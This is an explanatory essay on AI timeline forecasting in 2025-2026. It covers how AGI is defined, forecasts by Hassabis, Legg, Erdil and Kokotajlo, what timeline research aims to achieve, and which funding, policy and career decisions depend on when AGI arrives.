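# Is AI timeline forecasting worth doing, and who should do it?

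## What is an AI timeline, and who forecasts it?

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated threshold. Most often the threshold is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive work. Some forecasters instead use transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change civilisation, for instance by doubling the rate of technological progress. Others forecast the full automation of AI research, when AI systems can do all the work of developing better AI systems. Academics, professional forecasters, company executives and podcasters all publish timelines. The estimates matter to anyone making long-term plans, such as a student starting a doctorate or a ministry drafting a law that will take effect in the 2030s.

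### Reading a timeline

A properly stated timeline is a probability distribution over years. It gives the chance that AI reaches the threshold in each year, and some chance that it never does. News reports usually give only a single date or a short range. A hypothetical forecast made at the end of 2026 shows how much a single date leaves out.

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
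|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 14% | 22% |
| 2029 | 12% | 34% |
| 2030 | 10% | 44% |
| 2031 | 8% | 52% |
| 2032–2035 | 16% (4% a year) | 68% |
| 2036–2045 | 15% (1.5% a year) | 83% |
| 2046–2055 | 7% (0.7% a year) | 90% |
| After 2055, or never | 10% | – |

The most likely single year is 2028, although the forecaster gives a 78% chance that the threshold will not have been reached by the end of that year. The median, the year by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival, is 2031. The 80% interval runs from 2028, when the cumulative probability reaches 10%, to 2055, when it reaches 90%. A journalist could truthfully report either that this forecaster thinks 2028 is the most likely year or that the forecaster thinks the threshold will probably be reached after 2030.

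AI timelines tend to have this lopsided shape, because the threshold cannot arrive in the past but can arrive very late. (It is also why forecasters seldom quote an average year. Any chance of "never" leaves the average without a finite value.)

The median also changes as time passes. Suppose 2028 ends and the event hasn't happened. The forecaster removes the 22% probability assigned to the years that have passed and rescales the remaining 78%. This moves the median from 2031 to 2034, even though the forecaster has learned only that the event didn't happen in those two years. So a median that moves later is weak evidence that the earlier forecast was a mistake.

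### Arrival of what?

Definitions of AGI differ in what they measure as well as in how strict they are. METR's *AGI*, a short guide from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, includes a 1997 definition written with international security in mind. It requires systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can serve in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. *Position* (2023), a paper on grading levels of AGI, argues that brain-like complexity now looks unnecessary, since today's models do well without learning as humans do. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, as measured with a standard theory of human cognitive abilities from psychology.

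Even one person's definition of AGI can change. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind, helped popularise the term AGI in 2001 and later described it on social media as better than typical human performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks that humans can typically do. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that Legg had changed the definition the two had discussed in public a year before. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Marcus also doubted the forecast.

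How AGI is defined can shift a forecast by several years. Legg now separates "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, from "full AGI", which covers the entire range of human cognition, including devising a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* summarises an interview in which Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

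People disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that it had, after OpenAI unveiled its GPT-6 Astra model (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6*). Eight days later, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Legg called such a declaration premature. The new institute, which Legg helps to direct, reserves the term for a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, and notes that current systems still fail at some basic tasks. Huang and Legg were judging the same generation of models, so much of their disagreement is probably about what "AGI" means.

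Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world rather than by comparison with humans. It could come before AGI if less general systems are enough, or well after it if factories, laws and habits are slow to change. Automated AI research is a narrower threshold, which forecasters watch because it might speed up all later progress. Using its date to forecast AGI requires a further assumption about the size of that speedup, which is among the most disputed assumptions in the field.

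Some forecasts are also conditional. In an interview published on 16 November 2026, Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. Patel (2026) notes in *Paul Christiano* that this figure assumes nobody slows development down. Without that condition, a forecaster would also have to predict politics.

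### Who makes the forecasts

Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts have surveyed thousands of researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences, asking when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

Trend extrapolation takes a measurable quantity and extends its past trend into the future. METR does this with an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The research group Epoch AI tracks computing power, costs and test scores.

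Quantitative models are meant to represent the causes behind such lines, including how much computation a given ability requires, how quickly computation gets cheaper, and how far AI speeds up its own development. Ajeya Cotra produced an influential one in 2020 at the funder Open Philanthropy, using the human brain to estimate the computation needed. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has built more recent ones. It also writes scenarios, which describe one possible course of events in detail. Its best known are *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*. The year in a scenario's title is not necessarily the group's median forecast, though readers often assume it is.

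In panels and tournaments, selected participants answer precisely worded questions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs several, and often recruits both domain experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. Prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold are open to anyone and combine the answers into a running estimate.

These methods draw on each other. A model may use METR's trend as an input, and a survey respondent may have seen forecasts on Metaculus, so agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Company leaders and commentators also make personal forecasts, which attract the most press and often come with the least explanation of the reasoning. To assess accuracy over a short period, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*,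 scored superforecasters, the public, AI experts and company leaders against 18 months of actual progress.

### How far apart forecasts stood in late 2026

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, expects AGI within two to three years, or roughly 2028 or 2029. The forecast comes from a *Wall Street Journal* profile, which Kanchwala described on 22 October 2026 in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Hassabis uses a demanding definition of AGI, the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

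Hassabis's forecast has shortened quickly. A Chinese account of the interview, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), reports that in April he called AGI very likely within five years, and in June he gave a range of three to five years. Four months passed between the June and October statements, so both ends of the range would have shortened by four months if his expected dates had stayed the same. Instead, the near end moved from mid-2029 to late 2028, and the far end from mid-2031 to late 2029. The earlier figures are a little uncertain because, as Kanchwala points out, other outlets report different ones. Hassabis also attached no probability to the range. It might be an 80% interval or a loose way of stating a median, and nobody could score it without knowing which.

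In an interview summarised by The Decoder, Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028. That date is close to Hassabis's, but it refers to a lower threshold. Legg allowed three to six years between minimal and full AGI, which puts full AGI in the early 2030s, later than Hassabis's date for something similar. Forecasts with similar dates can therefore differ by years when compared at the same threshold. Legg may have revised either of his figures since.

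Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers at length, would have said earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. On 13 November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI as good as the best humans at AI research is at most a couple of years away and possibly a couple of months. Patel expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field to follow by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Patel changed position mainly because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics, which Patel takes as a preview of AI research because both offer many well-defined problems whose answers a machine can check.

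In a conversation published on 27 November, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), which summarises the discussion, gives Erdil's median for "full automation" as 2040 but does not define the term. The other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, put the chance of the same explosion above 50% and thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027.

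Erdil and Kokotajlo were answering the same question, so different definitions cannot explain that last gap. Erdil says they disagree about how far AI can improve itself with a fixed amount of computing power and real-world data. Kokotajlo expects large gains, while Erdil thinks the evidence is too limited for much confidence.

Hassabis, Legg and Erdil all work for the same company and have an insider's view of frontier AI, but they forecast different dates.

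### Is more of this work worth its cost?

Whether timeline research has been worth doing is a separate question from whether more of it is worth doing. The first is about total value, or everything the work has achieved so far, and the second is about marginal value, or what the next hour or dollar would add. People learned a great deal from the first serious survey of AI researchers in decades, but they may learn little from a tenth survey with similar questions.

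Miles Brundage, then working on policy at OpenAI, argued in 2022 in *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* that further work on timelines would add less than early work had. The early work had gathered enough expert opinion and careful argument to establish AGI within the century as a serious possibility. The remaining work was mostly to raise confidence, refine definitions and reconcile forecasts that were based on different questions. Brundage guessed that people had already put at least dozens of person-years into the subject, and possibly hundreds or thousands. Brundage still considered timelines far more valuable than a random research topic and wanted some people with special skills to continue, but thought others expected too much from further work.

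Brundage made this judgement of marginal value before ChatGPT existed, and such judgements become outdated faster than judgements of total value. In 2022 people debated whether AGI might come this century, while now they debate whether it will come in 2028 or 2040. Both dates are close enough to affect long-term plans people are making today, so narrowing the range could be worth more than Brundage supposed, if research can do it.

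The forecast would also have to be decision-relevant, which means it could change which option someone should choose. Suppose a foundation must choose between a one-year project and a training programme that produces results after eight years. Learning that the median forecast is 2045 rather than 2040 would probably not change its choice, but learning that it is 2029 might. The value of information is how much learning something before making a decision is expected to improve the outcome. If no possible finding would change the choice, that value is zero for that decision.

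The value of a better timeline forecast depends on the decision it would inform, as the disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo shows. By Patel's account, they agreed that the difference between their probabilities is not huge and that society needs a sensible plan on either figure. Research to establish which of them is right would therefore be worth almost nothing for deciding whether to start planning. Its value is less clear for deciding whether to slow AI companies down now. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, while Kokotajlo expects humans to lose control within a couple of years unless the companies slow substantially. Better evidence about dates might change either of their minds, but it might not, because they also disagree about how future AIs would treat people, which a timeline can't settle.

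## What is timeline research meant to achieve?

AI timeline research is meant partly to help people choose between options. Researchers and funders also hope it will persuade people that advanced AI is a serious prospect, teach them how AI progress works, make people's views testable, and train or find people with good judgement. For each aim, several steps must succeed before a piece of research leads to a better outcome, and different aims can fail at different steps.

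### Informing choices

The most direct use of timeline research is to help people make plans based on a published trend. In CBMM's *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, a talk from about 2025 on the website of an MIT research centre, the speaker showed young scientists that the length of task AI can complete was doubling roughly every seven months. If the trend continued, AI would be able to complete a full day's intellectual work, with a 50% success rate, in early 2027. A student who believed this could avoid a thesis made up mostly of work AI would soon do.

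AI reached this level earlier than forecast, at least in software. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, reported in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that by July 2026 the best models often completed tasks that take a professional 12 to 24 hours. The forecast was wrong by a year at most, which would hardly have mattered to a student planning a four- or five-year doctorate.

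Miles Brundage gave examples of larger choices that depend on timelines in *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated*. Someone might seek as much influence as possible now if they expect AGI soon, or spend years building skills if they expect a long wait. A policy that takes decades to work may be useless if AGI arrives first.

Governments can use a forecast without believing it is the most likely outcome. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares AGI with a crisis over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on its probability. On this approach, research only has to show that an early arrival of AGI is plausible and would have serious consequences. The report also recommends deciding in advance which events should make officials reconsider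 their plans. For example, if AI systems could complete several-week software projects on their own, officials would need to revisit any plan that assumes AGI is a long way off.

Sarma and colleagues also think that officials have neglected forecasts partly because a probability alone doesn't show them what their own actions would change. They therefore propose conditional forecasts, such as how the expected date would move under different levels of investment or different diplomatic agreements.

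### Persuading people that AGI is a serious prospect

Timeline research can also give outsiders credible evidence that AGI is worth taking seriously, and some of them may then work on its risks, fund that work or regulate AI companies. Brundage argued in July 2022 that research had already delivered most of this benefit. Surveys showed that AI researchers considered AGI plausible this century, and experts had repeatedly predicted too little progress. Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, had written a book that took AGI seriously. Detailed reports reached similar conclusions even with very conservative assumptions about computing power, and some official government reports mentioned AGI without dismissing it.

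Brundage doubted that slightly more and better evidence of this sort would persuade anyone who was still unconvinced. He also thought it didn't need to, since governments often make policy without a consensus. Anyone who wanted to raise the alarm could instead point to what AI could already do.

In a comment on John Wentworth's *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (2022), Ivan Vendrov explained why people kept asking for such evidence anyway. He guessed that for many people, the decision to work on AI safety at all depends on when AGI will arrive. These people far outnumber the researchers already in the field who are choosing between approaches. Vendrov added that robust, easily followed models showing that AGI could come soon had proved a good way to convince people.

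Even so, Vendrov thought that the next hour of forecasting would be better spent on other questions. The two positions are compatible because a model that convinced one student can convince the next. A steady supply of newcomers is therefore more a reason to explain and update existing work than to produce new research.

By late 2026 the argument had moved on from whether AGI is possible. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) describes a group of "responsible" sceptics that includes the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. Williams thinks their strongest arguments are about speed and scale. AI may improve itself more slowly than enthusiasts expect, and society may take longer to change, but neither point contradicts the enthusiasts' view of where AI is heading.

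Some sceptics reject long-range forecasting itself. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will spread gradually, as earlier technologies did. They say they do not find it "necessary or useful to envision a world further ahead" than they have attempted (quoted in dkalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology*), so a more precise date for AGI is unlikely to interest them.

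Gary Marcus said in December 2026 that AGI will not arrive in 2027, according to Anadolu Agency's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*. Many people with short timelines would agree. For example, the hypothetical forecaster in the previous section, whose median was 2031, gave a 92% chance that AGI would not arrive in 2027.

It is harder to say what most AI researchers think now, because the latest large survey that Sarma and colleagues cite was conducted in 2023. Its median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and probably changed the answers more than any timeline paper did.

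Surveys of the public give mixed results. Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023 the median American expected AGI in two years, though the survey didn't define the term. In *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a survey of 1,026 Swedes, respondents thought AGI much less likely than medical breakthroughs from AI. Only 25% of those invited took part.

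In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people change their minds when AI is forecast to arrive sooner. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth read no date. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the three dates taken together made people modestly more worried about unemployment. The dates had little effect on when people expected job losses or on their support for retraining and a universal basic income.

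Among the individual dates, only 2060 significantly increased worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that readers may have found that date more credible, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance. A short passage in a survey is also a weak test of how a detailed report might affect readers.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a more intensive attempt at persuasion, a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The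 event was about AI risk, not timelines, and it attracted people who were already worried, but the results fit Brundage's expectation that people who already know the arguments are hard to persuade.

Some well-informed people changed their minds in late 2025 and 2026, mostly because of what AI could do. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, said in October 2025 that AI agents would take another decade to work properly. Wiblin recounts that two months later Karpathy tried some new coding agents and wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Dwarkesh Patel also shortened his forecast after AI's results in mathematics.

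On the whole, Brundage was right about persuasion, though one kind of timeline work, measuring the pace of AI progress, still helps to persuade people. A programmer impressed by a new tool can't tell from that experience whether AI in general is speeding up. To find out, Wiblin turned to METR's time horizons and to an Epoch AI index that combines 40 benchmarks. Campaigners may not need even these measurements. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that everyday concerns such as jobs, relationships and mental health can mobilise the public and create demand for regulation, and none of these concerns depends on a date for AGI.

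### Learning how AI progress works

Forecasting a date forces people to spell out what they think drives progress, and that may be more useful than the date. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a similar reason for writing *AI 2027*, saying that the group knew of no good scenario that tried to play events all the way through. An author who has to describe every step will notice the steps that nobody has thought about.

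Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and a central question for them is what the first dangerous system will look like. Its architecture, or basic design, may be the transformer used in today's language models or something nobody has invented yet. Daniel Paleka, another commenter on Wentworth's essay, pointed out that methods for understanding the inner workings of transformers might fail completely on another architecture. Paleka thought the date mattered as a clue to the design, because AGI that arrives within ten years will probably resemble current models.

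Wentworth agreed that the design matters and said the main benefit of timeline work is evidence about the design. But in that case, he argued, most people who estimate dates would do more useful work by asking directly which architecture will "take off" first, or what properties it will have. The design determines the date, so a forecaster who starts from the date is reasoning backwards.

Adam Jermyn replied that some facts affect when AGI arrives without first affecting its design. If humanity permanently lost the ability to make computer chips, AGI would come much later, and researchers would have time to discover more efficient architectures that nobody can build today. The first AGI would then be more likely to use one of those architectures.

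Each of them is partly right, as a simple example shows. Suppose that today's architecture would take 5 years to reach AGI and an undiscovered one would take 12. AGI then arrives in 5 years, through today's architecture. Now suppose a chip shortage lengthens the first route to 20 years and the second, which needs fewer chips, to 15. AGI then arrives in 15 years, through the new architecture. In general, the faster route determines both when AGI arrives and which architecture it uses.

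Both answers therefore come from the same estimates, one for each route. Jermyn is right that nobody can say which architecture will come first without estimating how long each would take. Wentworth had already partly conceded this, accepting that which comes first depends in part on how long today's architecture would take if nothing replaced it. But a forecaster who publishes only "15 years" leaves out the breakdown by route, which an alignment researcher needs. Timeline studies would be more useful to alignment researchers if they gave a separate estimate for each route.

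Events since 2022 have made today's architecture look like the stronger candidate. Wiblin writes that coding agents became reliable in late 2025 without visible progress on the supposed missing ingredients, such as the ability to keep learning after training. His best explanation is that companies used more data and computing power.

Asking about architectures directly has the drawback that good evidence about which design will work also helps AI companies decide what to build, as Thane Ruthenis warned in the same discussion.

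### Making views testable

People who can't judge the arguments about AI themselves have to defer to someone else's forecast. Dated predictions can help them decide whom to trust, because once the date passes, they can check whether a prediction came true and adjust their trust in the person who made it.

Brundage has doubts about timeline research, but he has put his own views to such a test. In December 2024 he and Marcus agreed a bet, set out in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, on whether AI will be able to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to making Nobel-calibre discoveries. If AI succeeds, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it doesn't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Judged only by the money, the bet makes sense for Brundage only if he puts the chance of success above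 about 91% (20,000 divided by 22,000). Marcus's beliefs can't be inferred from the odds in the same way, and the two men warn readers against doing so.

Scoring predictions is harder than making them. *2025 in AI predictions* grades Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year as "mostly false", but adds that AI's uneven abilities make it difficult to evaluate. Aidan McLau made a much clearer prediction, giving a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics during 2025. None did, although AI solved one in 2026. The miss is weak evidence about McLau's judgement, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster will be wrong on 40% of such predictions.

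A set of predictions is more informative than a single one. For example, *hurtling through 2026* (2026) names two tasks in each of five areas, including video games and mathematics. It gives AI about an 80% chance of completing one task in each pair by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance of completing the other. If those probabilities are right, AI should complete about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones. Ten predictions are too few to separate skill from luck, but a few years of them might be enough.

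No record of this kind tests a forecast of AGI directly, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. They recommend tournaments on intermediate milestones. These would show who predicts AI progress well over a year or two, but the same people might not be the best at predicting it over ten years.

### Training and finding people with good judgement

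Forecasting may also teach people to judge evidence better, if they write down a probability, see the result and look for their mistake. They could then use that skill in other work. A public record can also help employers find able people. Joel Becker, once the top-ranked trader on Manifold, went on to work at METR. Epoch AI invited a lawyer with one of the best records on Metaculus to write about how quickly robot production could grow.

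These cases are weak evidence, because both people moved into work close to forecasting and may have had good judgement before they began. Forecasting AGI dates is also poor practice, since a forecaster may wait decades for a single result. Questions that resolve within months provide far more feedback, so this aim is a much better reason to do forecasting in general than to do timeline research.

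### What each chain needs

A forecast has to be accurate enough for its purpose, someone has to believe it, and it has to change a decision. The five aims differ in how accurate the forecast must be, who must believe it, and which decision it must change.

| Aim | What must be accurate | Who must believe it | What must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing choices | The date, to within the range where the best option changes | The person choosing | A career, research plan, policy or budget |
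| Persuading people | The claim that AGI could come soon | People who have not yet made up their minds | Whether they work on AI's risks, or support action |
| Learning how progress works | The account of what drives progress | Researchers | What they study |
| Making views testable | The scoring | People who rely on others' forecasts | Whom they trust |
| Training and finding people | The feedback | Forecasters and employers | How people reason, or whom an organisation hires |

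Persuasion is the easiest of these aims to get wrong without noticing, because a mistaken forecast can persuade people just as well as a correct one. If a student leaves university because of a confident but mistaken date, the forecast has persuaded them but misinformed their choice. When the aim is to test views, a forecast that proves badly wrong is still useful if it shows people whom to stop trusting.

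Only the first aim requires the date to be roughly right. It also requires that people would act differently if they knew the date, which is the condition Brundage doubted most.

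## Which decisions depend on when advanced AI arrives?

In *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated*, Miles Brundage accepted that people should act differently if AGI is one year away than if it is a hundred years away. But he thought most useful actions would be the same across the range of dates he considered reasonable in 2022.

### The case for ignoring the date

Brundage gave examples from everyday AI policy work that he wanted done as quickly as possible, whatever the date of AGI. AI companies need better habits about what research to publish, more rigorous ways to assess risk, and closer contact with competitors so that they don't each have to reinvent the same safeguards. Governments need to start regulating seriously, and companies and governments both need competent, well-intentioned staff. Much of this work will also be useful later, because a company that assesses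 today's models carefully gains experience it can use on the next ones.

He also doubted that people could do much with an accurate forecast, even if they believed it. He started from a dilemma described by David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology. When a technology is new, people can still change its course but don't know enough about its effects to choose well. By the time they understand the effects, the technology is much harder to change. Collingridge proposed proceeding step by step, with policies that governments can reverse.

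Forecasting might help resolve the dilemma by supplying some of the later knowledge early, though Brundage thought it supplies less than people hope. He and his colleagues at OpenAI had been highly confident that AI would get much better at generating language and images between 2020 and 2022, partly because they knew what OpenAI and others were working on. He says this didn't help them prepare very much. People still had to study each system once it existed, because they could not have anticipated some of the risks, and they had to coordinate with other organisations and alert everyone who had ignored the earlier projections.

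Brundage and his colleagues had better information than almost any outside forecaster, so this is good evidence that people can know a capability is coming without knowing how to make it safe. It is weaker evidence that forecasts can't help with larger choices. OpenAI could have used a correct forecast in 2020 to decide how many people to hire for this work by 2022, even without knowing what they would find.

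Brundage said one thing that would change his mind was a realistic example of two reasonable timelines leading to substantially different policies. Several people replied with examples, though not all were about policy.

### Budgets and slow projects

Carl Shulman, who has written widely on AI risk, pointed out that a forecast can change how much a funder should spend as well as what to spend it on. Suppose a safety project will be useful only if AGI arrives within ten years. If the estimated chance of that doubles, so does the chance that the project will be useful, and the funder should be willing to pay twice as much for it.

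Brundage asked for examples of projects large enough for this to matter. Shulman suggested funding a preferred frontier AI company, AI chip production and US political campaigns, which together could absorb tens of billions of dollars a year. He added protective equipment and better detection of new diseases, because funders weigh the benefits of such projects against those of AI work. Brundage conceded that support for an AI company could depend more on timelines than AI policy does. He said that if he rewrote the post, he would probably mention it as a prominent counterexample that justified some further timeline work.

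Whether to buy up the supply of advanced chips also depends on when AGI arrives. When this idea came up under John Wentworth's essay, he thought it could work only for a few years. He expected chip companies to raise their prices within months and their production within about two years. If someone bought the companies themselves, he expected new ones to enter the market within about five. The plan would therefore look clearly worthwhile only to a funder who expected AGI within roughly five years. Whether AGI is 30 or 100 years away would not affect the decision.

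Shulman also argued that AI timelines reduce the value of slow projects in every field. If the median date for AGI is 20 years away, a technology that takes 30 years to have an effect is less than half as important as it would otherwise be, because AGI will probably arrive first. The hypothetical forecaster in the first section gave AGI a 68% chance of arriving by the end of 2035, so by that forecast a project that has no effect until after 2035 keeps 32% of its value. These figures assume that the project is worthless once AGI exists, which is sometimes too pessimistic. A stockpile of protective equipment, for example, might be more useful after AGI than before it.

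An advocate of using genetic technology to raise human intelligence reports that several funders have declined to support it because they think AGI is coming too soon. A funder who puts the chance of AGI within 20 years at 90% would give a 20-year project a 10% chance of finishing in time. Lowering that estimate to 40% raises the project's chance to 60%, which makes its expected value six times as high.

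Another commenter on Brundage's post took a position between his and Shulman's. The commenter thought it worth knowing whether the chance of AGI by 2050 is 1% or more than 10%, but cared much less whether it is one-third or two-thirds, because a 10% chance is already enough to put alignment at or near the top of someone's priorities. This is convincing for a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to work on AI safety at all. But Shulman's rule still applies to a budget, which would double if the estimate rose from one-third to two-thirds.

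The commenter cared even less about the difference between a 15% and a 30% chance by 2030. Someone else then asked about a much larger difference, between a 50% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance by 2027. Forecasters differ by less than that, but still by more than a decade. In late 2026, Ege Erdil's median for full automation was about 13 years later than Daniel Kokotajlo's date for automated AI research.

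### Governing AI before or after 2030

A few months later, Siméon Campos replied to Brundage, arguing that the right approach to governance depends on whether AGI comes before or after 2030. Before 2030, one of the fewer than 15 companies already trying to build AGI would probably succeed first, so it would make sense to concentrate on persuading those companies to be careful. After 2030, governments and Chinese companies would be more likely to lead. Civil servants and the safety community in China would then matter more, and both take years to develop.

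Campos also gave a 70% chance that national policy would have no strong positive effect if AGI came before 2030, because advocates have to win over the public before politicians will act. A commenter disagreed, expecting governments to be central as soon as anyone came near advanced AI, and pointed to the European Union's proposed AI Act. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, with its duties applying in stages after that. The commenter was right that legislators would act before 2030, but laws are slow, as Campos said, and a law that takes three or four years to come into force is of little use to someone who expects AGI in two years.

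A small change in advanced AI's arrival date probably matters much less once there is enough time to pass a law. A participant in a later discussion of timelines argued that if society faces 90% unemployment or a threat to its existence, it needs the same policies whether that happens in five years or seven.

### How long the work takes

Wentworth reached a conclusion similar to Brundage's by asking how long different kinds of alignment work take. In August 2022 he estimated that a team could implement, test and deploy the best existing idea for aligning AI in about 18 months. He thought it would probably take under six months, but allowed extra time because software projects tend to overrun. He concluded that if AGI is further away than 18 months, nobody needs to start building the current best idea yet, and researchers should look for better ones whether AGI is 10 years away or 100.

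He put the threshold for recruitment at about five years. A brilliant young person may need three to five years of study before making any important progress, while a more experienced person can contribute now but may not improve much. Someone who expects AGI in three years should therefore hire the experienced person, but someone who expects it in ten or 30 years can train the newcomer.

On this reasoning, a change in the forecast matters only if it changes whether there is enough time to do the work. The disagreement in the comments on Wentworth's essay was largely about how much time the work needs. The commenter sudo argued that some theoretical research, such as defining what an agent is, could be very valuable but is unlikely to produce useful results without many years of effort. Better ways of confining a dangerous AI might be ready sooner but provide only a few extra weeks. If so,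 the advice to "look for better ideas" would mean different work for someone with 10 years than for someone with 100.

Wentworth replied that the most important foundational research solves problems that hold back many approaches, so it becomes useful well before the whole programme is complete. His own work on abstraction began with questions about the nature of agents, but he thought it might also help researchers build tools for understanding existing AI systems. The date of AGI matters little to a researcher choosing a topic if most foundational work is like this, but a great deal if the work is useful only once it is complete.

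The relevant threshold is longer than 18 months for research that suits only one kind of AI. Daniel Paleka worried that methods for understanding transformers might fail on another architecture. In the AI company Anthropic's 2022 papers on the subject, he saw only one insight that might apply more widely, which was that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. A researcher who expects AGI within ten years can therefore specialise in transformers with some confidence, but doing so is riskier for one who expects it in 20.

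The commenter jacob_cannell also used ten years as a threshold, for a different reason. Scientists tend to contribute to a new technology early and engineers late. Others had worked out the basic principles of aerodynamics decades before the Wright brothers were testing aircraft. jacob_cannell argued that if AGI is less than ten years away, most of the theory behind it already exists, and it is probably unwise to start a research career that will produce nothing for five years. If AGI is less than five years away, a theorist might do better to retrain as a research engineer.

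*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues against dropping theoretical research altogether if timelines are short, because unfinished research may still be useful when AI systems could complete it. Human researchers would need to understand a problem well enough to direct an AI towards it and judge which lines of work are promising. Without that understanding, they would have to rely more on the AI's judgement.

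One commenter agreed that a half-finished paper on decision theory is better than nothing, but guessed that short timelines still make such work about ten times less useful. It takes time from more immediate safety work, and a mistaken theory might lead the AI in the wrong direction. Others disagreed about whether AI companies would have to approve the research or whether outsiders could do it with publicly available models. AI's rapid progress in mathematics during 2026 makes handing research to AI more plausible, at least where a machine can check the answer. People still have to choose the right problem, and an AI's solution to the alignment problem is much harder to check than a proof.

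### Reacting to every new forecast

In 2025 Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, argued that a strong plan shouldn't depend on each change in the forecasts. Her group calls for an indefinite pause in the development of frontier AI models until it is safe to continue, and she thinks this is the right demand whether AI progresses quickly or slowly. In her view, a strategy is too fragile if people change it whenever a company releases a better model.

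One observer had seen people abandon projects that might have had their greatest effect in 2029, then spend months looking for something faster and, in her view, usually worse. They mistakenly treated the median forecast date for AGI as a deadline. A project that peaks in 2029 may do some good in 2027, and AGI has an even chance of arriving after the median date. In *Broad timelines*, Toby Ord similarly advises people to plan for a wide range of dates.

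Recent shifts in forecasts support Elmore on this point. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* says that many people became much more excited about AI in early 2025, largely because of new reasoning models, and then changed their minds. Forecasts shortened again in late 2025 and 2026. Someone who changed plans each time would have done so three times in about two years, and might have finished nothing.

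A commenter who writes career advice for 80,000 Hours agreed that people shouldn't adjust their plans from month to month, but thought forecasts changed enough between 2022 and 2024 that many people should have reconsidered their plans. The commenter also defended slow career paths, because building skills or an organisation can give someone about ten times as much influence. Even with a 50% chance that the influence comes too late, the expected gain would be fivefold.

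Another reply to Elmore listed decisions that better timeline forecasts would improve. Campaigners need to know whether the current US administration will make the most important decisions about AI, since that determines which politicians to approach. They also need to know whether the people making those decisions will remember what anyone said in 2025. If not, public statements would be less valuable relative to research or training. Philanthropists have to decide when to spend their money.

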